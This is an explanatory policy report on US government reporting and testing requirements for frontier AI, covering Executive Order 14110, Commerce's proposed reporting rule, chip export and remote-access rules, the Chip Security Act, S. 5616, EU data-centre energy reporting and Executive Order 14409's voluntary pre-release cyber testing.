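The bureau did not explain why it had changed the cluster conditions. The faster network requirement leaves out clusters with slower links. Dropping the condition about a single data centre brings in clusters spread over several buildings, provided that the links between them are fast enough. This closes a loophole, because a company could have stayed under the original cluster threshold by dividing its chips between two neighbouring sites. Morrison Foerster had expected that some companies would be tempted to build just under the order's thresholds, as Nvidia had done when it designed chips just below the limits in American export controls.

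The words "without sparsity" meant that the lower peak rate applied, which gives the higher number of chips. But the proposal didn't specify a number format, and chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. An H100's peak rate roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so companies could still have disagreed by a factor of two.

The reporting requirement for models was similarly unclear. The order's threshold applied to the total computing power used to train a model, while the proposed rule's applied to a training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later 4 × 10^25 to refine the model. The total is above the threshold, but neither stage is. The bureau defined training to include both pre-training and refinement, which suggests that it wanted to count both, but it did not explain when two stages make up one run.

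### How many companies, and how much work

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. It expected the number of companies to grow as AI advanced, but thought updates to the thresholds might limit that growth.

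It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. With 15 respondents, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two working weeks for one employee every quarter. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be trivial for a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Business groups still objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main American business lobby, told the department that it had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. But if annual reports looked only six months ahead, a company could plan, start and finish a one-month training run between two reports. The department would have had to give up much of its early warning or require companies to forecast a whole year.

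Companies may have worried more about how the information would be used than about the hours needed to report it. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a client memo by Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that the answers could inform future export controls on AI models. The bureau that collected the reports would also write those controls.

*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could report. Under BIS's proposal, officials would have learned about a company's safety tests only from the company. An employee who knew of a worrying result that the company had left out would have had no way to report it through the proposed system.

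### Why the government wanted the reports

The bureau justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military and related programmes. Makers of aircraft and tanks already used AI to improve their equipment's manoeuvrability. Makers of satellites and radar used it to pick signals out of noise, and security firms used it to detect cyberattacks. The bureau expected large general-purpose models to improve these products further, and thought American industry would have to adopt the models to remain competitive.

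From this it drew several reasons for wanting information. The government needed to know how many companies were building these models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate development. It needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon or vehicle could kill people. It also needed to know how companies protected their models, since the military could hardly depend on one that an enemy could disable or manipulate.

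The last reason, which was closer to the public debate about AI safety, was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models against the United States, for instance to develop weapons. Red-team results would show which dangerous abilities developers had already found. The government could then decide whether to pay for countermeasures, or whether companies needed better safeguards against theft and misuse.

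In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that accompanied the rule, Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the reports as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defence industries. When Biden signed the order, Toner had given a simpler reason: a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, so the government was asking for more information. Toner's explanation seems to fit section 4.2 better, since the section includes questions about bioweapons and self-replication. The bureau probably emphasised military supply in large part because of the statute it had to rely on.

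### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

That statute was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War. Republicans attacked Biden's use of it almost at once. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called that use inconsistent because Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota denied that there was a national emergency on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

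Twenty states also objected in a letter to Raimondo in early 2024. The office of the Utah Attorney General, who led the effort, summarised their argument that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology through mandatory testing and reporting. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, also argued that section 4.2 stretched the Act too far.

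Chilson set out the legal objection in most detail, arguing that the Act exists to deal with threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defence needs. In this view, there was no such threat, since the United States led the world in AI and the White House seemed, if anything, to be worried about too much of it. Reports would not have relieved a shortage anyway, because they do not increase the supply of AI. Nor could the president use the Act to act before Congress did, when it had 28 AI bills before it.

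The government responded that its critics had a different part of the Act in mind. Section 4.2 relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, not on Title I, which lets it direct what companies produce. The legal site Lawfare drew this distinction in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared to be threatening to use Title I in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. Lawfare considered using Title I a far bigger step.

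The provision, 50 U.S.C. 4555(a), authorises the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. It expressly includes information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. Presidents had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to the bureau.

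This answers some of the objections. The provision doesn't mention an emergency, so the reports could be lawful even if Rounds is right that there wasn't one. The government also doesn't have to prove a shortage before it studies an industry, since the purpose of the study is to find out whether supply is adequate. And a president doesn't bypass Congress by using a power that Congress has delegated, so the question is how far that power extends.

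The scope of the reports is harder to defend. The bureau's usual surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, which clearly help to assess an industry. Test results on whether a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen are less directly related to that purpose. The bureau connected the two by arguing that officials might need to invest in countermeasures. That argument is not absurd, but it has several steps, and a sceptical judge might have rejected one of them.

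The duration of the duty was also unusual. Egan and colleagues explain that the rule would have turned industry surveys into continuing periodic reports. Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the March hearing, complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not a temporary emergency. A company could leave the proposed system after seven quarters with nothing to report, but the system had no end date. However, the provision allows the president to "require such reports" as are needed without limiting how often, and a single survey of an industry that changes every few months would soon be out of date.

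Chilson made perhaps the better point when Mace asked whether the same reasoning could justify demands on any emerging technology. He replied that the order offered no limiting principle. The bureau did not supply much of one when it later argued that AI was becoming integral to industries on which defence depends, since the same could be said of batteries, robotics or most software. Turner Lee, who defended the order at the hearing, answered that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated, and that Congress could solve the problem by doing so.

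No court decided the matter before Trump revoked the order. In Henshall's article, Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force and the Army, had called the use of the Act to compel disclosure "very aggressive" and open to challenge, but thought companies were unlikely to sue because nearly all of them were already working with the government voluntarily. He thought the government's position would be weaker if it also used the Act against developers of unsafe models. The text of the statute seems to support this view. The government had a reasonable, though untested, case for requiring reports, but that case would not have justified blocking a release.

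Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give an adversary a list of targets for espionage or cyberattack, and noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. The Act forbids the government to publish such reports unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, but this ban does not stop hackers from stealing them. The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

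### What Commerce collected, and what became of the rule

The bureau sent out one mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies that officials had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 29 January the White House announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, especially safety test results. The bureau later called the survey a pilot.

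The bureau has not said publicly how many companies received the survey or what they answered. The proposed rule indicates that some companies completed the survey, because it would have let those that had already submitted full answers report only changes since then. Without the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from the survey that the companies had not already told them voluntarily.

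Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the department did not issue a final version in the 101 days before Trump took office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry from that November, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. After Trump revoked the order, the department no longer had an instruction to finalise the rule. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule is not legally binding.

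If the bureau had made its proposed rule final, companies would probably have had to keep reporting after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, until the department repealed the rule. The bureau cited the order as authority for its proposal, but it also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under the Act, and both remained in force after the revocation.

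The survey power did not depend on Biden's order either. The bureau had surveyed defence industries before 2023, and in principle it could send AI developers another mandatory questionnaire while the Act remains in force. The Act is temporary, but Congress has extended it many times. The extension in effect when Lawfare described it in 2026 ran only through September of that year.

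## Reports on chips, cloud customers and data centres

Governments can get early warning of a powerful model by looking at hardware, because the owner of a large cluster has to order the chips, find a site and arrange the power supply well before anyone can train a model there. Few firms own such clusters, and they are hard to hide. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers in a cluster at Executive Order 14110's threshold could draw about 129 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes.

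A chip count is better for showing that a company hasn't trained a very large model than for showing that it has. A company with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. If officials know that it has never had more chips than that, they can be fairly confident that it hasn't trained a model that large. If it had 100,000 chips, they couldn't tell from the count alone whether it had trained one.

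A count of chips also does not show what the owner is doing with them, how any resulting model behaves or whether anyone has tested it. A developer can also rent computing power from several cloud companies at once, and then none of them knows the total.

Most American proposals on hardware therefore add a question about who is using the chips or where the chips have gone.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

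Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which is rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. These companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

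The White House based this part of the order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act. The emergency powers act requires a national emergency, and Biden used one that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. That is why the duty applied only to foreign customers and referred to cyberattacks, while the neighbouring section 4.2(a) also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

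Cloud capacity is often sold through resellers. If a firm in Dubai resold an American company's capacity to a customer elsewhere, it would have to report the customer's training run to the American company, which would pass the report to the Commerce Department. The American company would have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that refused to report.

The interim threshold covered fewer runs than it appears to, because a cloud company had to report a run only if it passed both the order's general model threshold and its cluster threshold. A foreign customer who rented 50,000 H100s, as in the earlier example, could therefore have trained a 10^26-operation model without triggering a report. Commerce had the power to change these conditions, and would have needed to do so to cover such runs.

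The order also called for foreign resellers to check customers' identities, with no computing threshold, so somebody renting one small server for a website would have gone through the same checks as somebody renting 100,000 chips. Resellers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and when and from which internet addresses the customer used the account.

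Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024, combining the training reports with identity checks by American cloud companies. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to collect training reports, but the instruction on identity checks remained in force because it came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

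Even if the rule had been made final, a cloud company would have had difficulty telling whether a customer was training a model or serving users. The company knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the customer could have carried out. But it doesn't normally look at the customer's data or code, so it would have had to ask the customer or infer the answer from patterns in power use and network traffic.

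### Export licences and remote access

Export licensing is another way to collect this information. A company that needs a licence has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose. Licensing is stronger than a reporting duty because the bureau can refuse, but the bureau learns only about transactions that need a licence.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau tried to extend licensing to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for purchases of advanced chips. The rule also created an export classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have had to account to the bureau for where they sent these models as well as the hardware. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration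 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The bureau formally rescinded most of the rule, including the classification for weights, in November 2026.

The same rule also closed a gap in the older controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China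 had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

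"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the bureau already used for chips. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on:

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The chip's TPP is the same at its 8-bit rate, which is twice as fast but uses half as many bits. Using TPP therefore avoids the dispute over number formats that Commerce's 2024 proposal on clusters did not resolve.

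The threshold is very low by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But the bureau wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and 760 chips can serve a lot of users. It is worried about weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, most of which would have been missed by a threshold set at the size of a frontier training run.

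Operators can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centres" that share resources and balance work between them. The rule also applies when a data centre changes how its chips are used. For example, a data centre in Brazil that buys chips for local customers needs a licence when it later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

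To comply, data centres, chip foundries and exporters have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. They keep most of what they learn in their own files unless they apply for a licence. One part of the rule requires more direct reporting. The bureau now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This lets an American cloud company build in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while officials still learn where the chips went.

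The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products in an online shop. This is sensible, since few people would consider such software a military threat. But a recommender and a language model can run on the same chips, so counting the hardware isn't enough to tell whether the exemption applies. The operator also has to know what its customer is using the chips for.

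The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of those comments.

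### Where the chips end up

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check that a chip is still where its licence says it should be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether they have reached a forbidden destination.

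Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism. One is an on-site audit or inventory. Another uses a "ping", in which a server at a known location sends a request to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an authentic answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look nearer. This way of checking location depends on the chip signing its answers with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

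The bill as introduced in May 2025 also contained a form of incident reporting. An exporter would have to tell the bureau promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved to another place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it. This requirement is probably the most useful part for officials, who would otherwise have to look for missing chips among very large numbers of legitimate ones.

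Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, has two objections to the March text. First, it describes the audits as "periodic", and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back for the day. Second, it allows more time than the 2025 version did. Both points seem right as readings of the text, but neither is decisive, because Commerce could order audits at short notice and the one-year limit is a maximum.

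The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by Bloomberg and others. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. The negotiations may have changed details of the March text.

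### One bill for hardware, clouds and models

These instruments each cover one part of the chain. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have brought those parts under a single statute. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to receive reports from data-centre owners, chip sellers, cloud companies and developers. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in December 2024 with four cosponsors, including members of both parties and the independent Angus King.

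The bill defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The owner would have had to report their name and the site's location. Unlike Biden's order, the bill did not require the owner to report the site's computing power, so officials would have known that a site was above the threshold but not by how far.

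The office would write "know-your-customer" standards, modelled on the checks that banks make, for cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips when they deal with foreign persons. The seller would collect the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. It would also have to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Unlike section 4.2(c), this reporting requirement would not depend on a training run of any particular size, which helps if the customer is hiding its purpose, but the seller would have to judge what looks suspicious.

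The definition of a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" had three conditions:

- training compute of more than 10^26 operations
- general-purpose abilities, or a design meant to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- accessibility to users in the United States.

The second condition covers specialised biology models, but only above 10^26 operations. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the bill would have dropped almost all of the biology models that the order was meant to cover. The third condition is unclear about timing, because a model still in training has no users, yet the bill counted anybody who started a training run for a covered model as its developer. Presumably the sponsors meant models that Americans could eventually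 use.

Developers would have had much heavier duties than data-centre owners. They would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and report on how they did so. Before releasing a model, a developer would run the office's evaluation and submit the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model, and could prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and any breach of the act could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

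Combining the reports would have made each more useful. If a data centre in Texas appeared on the office's list, a cloud company reported a suspicious foreign customer there, and no developer had filed anything about a model, the office would at least know which data centre to ask about first. The office could also more easily check how much computing a developer claimed to have used against the capacity the developer had rented.

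The bill had gaps, however. The customer checks covered only foreigners, so a cloud company would not have reported an American start-up renting 50,000 chips. The bill did not require advance notice of a training run, which Commerce's proposed quarterly reports would have provided. It also defined "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a model, so a company could have used a dangerous model in-house without sending it for review.

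Only Congress could have changed the thresholds, though Commerce would have recommended changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. This would have protected companies from an agency that kept lowering the thresholds, but the definition might have stayed out of date for years. The bill had little chance of passing because Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, two weeks before the session ended and he retired from the Senate. It lapsed without a vote.

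### Reporting electricity instead of risk

The European Union already collects reports from data centres, but their purpose is to save energy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Under a 2024 delegated regulation, the first reports to a European database were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Operators report each site's owner, location, floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use, as well as how much of its waste heat is reused and how much of its energy is renewable. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

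Operators report figures for individual sites, but the public database shows only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the site figures confidential. The directive separately requires operators to make their information public, except for trade secrets, an exception broad enough to let them withhold many figures.

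Security officials could use some of the energy data that data centres report. A site's installed power limits the number of chips it can run, and its yearly electricity use suggests how heavily it used them. But a bank's servers and an AI cluster can look the same in an energy report, and a yearly report may arrive long after a training run has finished.

Energy thresholds are also far lower than the security thresholds for clusters. Converting both to numbers of H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server's power, shows roughly how large the difference is.

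| Measure | Threshold | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and S. 5616 | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 |
| November 2026 export rule | 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | 760 |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 390 |
| Clean Cloud Act, a US bill | 100 kilowatts | 80 |

An energy regulator needs to count all small data centres, because a thousand of them use as much electricity as one large centre of the same total size. Someone looking for frontier training runs can ignore most of the small ones.

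American energy officials have had more difficulty with mandatory surveys. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, used an emergency procedure to require electricity data from cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centres. An industry group and a mining company, Riot Platforms, sued over its use of that procedure. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey in February, and the agency soon agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about whether an emergency justified skipping the usual public comments, so a survey of AI data centres could still be lawful. But the case shows that a company can quickly stop a survey if the agency doesn't follow the proper procedure.

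The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, a Senate bill, would have set up a voluntary reporting system. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in 2025, would require annual reports on energy use and charge fees for high emissions.

### Privacy, cost and moving abroad

The privacy objection applies mainly to the identity checks. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners also affects Americans. The Biden order told Commerce to set limits on who could see the resellers' records, and S. 5616 called for privacy protections in its customer standards. Those provisions reduce the chance of misuse, but hackers could still steal the records from the companies. A better answer would be to check only customers who rent many chips, since few private individuals do.

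Location checks raise a different worry, about security. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" or back doors into chips would give hackers a way in. That is a serious argument against a mechanism for switching chips off remotely, but a chip can answer a ping used to check its location without having such a mechanism. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. This weakens the claim that location checks are impractical, although software that customers can decline is not much of a test of how well the checks would work against smugglers.

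The costs depend heavily on what officials ask for. An owner can report a data centre's address in a few minutes. Tracing a customer's ultimate owners through several holding companies takes lawyers, and the November rule requires this of operators with as few as 760 chips' worth of restricted business. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest, which would also cost money. The Biden order let Commerce exempt cloud companies and resellers that followed good security practices.

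Companies could also avoid a national reporting duty by moving abroad. Section 4.2(c) left this gap because it covered American cloud companies and their resellers but not a foreign company that owned its own chips. S. 5616 addressed the problem for models by applying its duties to any covered model that Americans could use, wherever the developer had trained it. The November rule is tied to the chip, so it applies to data centres in any country, and a manufacturer can't avoid it by building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server.

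A customer can still switch to chips outside American control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in late 2026 that China should have access to older generations of American technology to keep it dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll. He also acknowledged that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China despite the restrictions. Scott replied that Congress must end sales of advanced chips. If Huang is right about dependence, strict controls will over time leave American officials with fewer Chinese customers to ask about. For now, Chinese demand for rented American chips suggests that the alternatives are not good enough, and much of the licensing rule's effect depends on that.

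## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary government access to cyber-capable models

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal officials a new way to examine frontier models before release. Under the order, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model that is unusually good at hacking before they release it to other trusted partners.

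The process began in April, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days rather than 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

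### From a secret test to early access

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process to test what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials.

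The threshold is also classified, so developers can't look it up. The order therefore called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose which trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, will get the model early.

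The early access is meant to help defenders. A bank could use the model to find holes in its own software before attackers had the same tool. But the order doesn't limit how long the partners' head start may last, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order also counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the period would have no start date if a developer kept a model for its own staff.

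The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for flaws in ordinary software. If several companies use AI to scan the same hospital software, the clearinghouse is supposed to stop them duplicating work, confirm that any flaws they find are real and decide which patches should go out first. Companies take part voluntarily here as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

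Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

### What changed from the 2023 order

| | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a model | Training compute over 10^26 operations | Cyber capability, against a classified threshold |
| What the government gets | Written reports, including the company's own test results | Access to the model |
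| Earliest point | Planned training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Dangers in view | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a more reliable basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order provided. The argument has considerable merit, because training compute is only a proxy for ability and the order relied on whatever tests companies chose to run. Government testers with access to a model can test it themselves.

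Officials find out later, though, because they need a working model to test. In August, they encouraged companies to share models that were as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is sensible if the aim is to test the product customers will use, but it gives no warning of a training run. Access to a model also doesn't show how well the company protects the weights or how its staff use the model internally. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming, but they could presumably decline to answer.

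The new order is also narrower. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, unless the classified tests are broader than the order suggests.

Voluntary testing predates the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing before release since 2024, under agreements with the Commerce Department, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs those tests. The order gave security agencies the lead and NIST a consultative role.

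The public may have lost information as a result. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but did not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through the document with companies on 4 August.

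The known details come from leaks to Axios. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

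The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This is an odd gap in a scheme about hacking, because a check before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The list doesn't show which of them have handed over a model under the framework. Companies with less advanced systems seem likely to be left out. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reports complaints from smaller labs and a warning from critics that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

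The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect existing practice, since Anthropic worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on tests before it released Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos, in June.

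### Secrecy and its critics

The White House has said little to defend the secrecy. The official who spoke to Axios said only that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is stronger. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to score below the threshold without making it any safer, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Even the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, which calls for public criteria, accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified. But this argument doesn't apply to the framework, which the order did not classify, because knowing how the government chooses trusted partners wouldn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

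Another advantage is that the NSA can change its threshold as models improve, without the months of notice and comment that a Commerce rule would need. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that voluntary testing already gives the government what it needs, and that coercive powers could let officials hold up models to extract political concessions.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. Like critics of the 2023 order, it also warned that the information the government collected could attract attackers. The leaked exclusion of open models suggests its concern about narrow criteria was justified.

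The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the access needed to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities, so they could probably find technical errors. They are less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

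The lack of criteria for trusted partners also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suggests that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current arrangement outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

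### The Anthropic suspension

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter telling it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from the department. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

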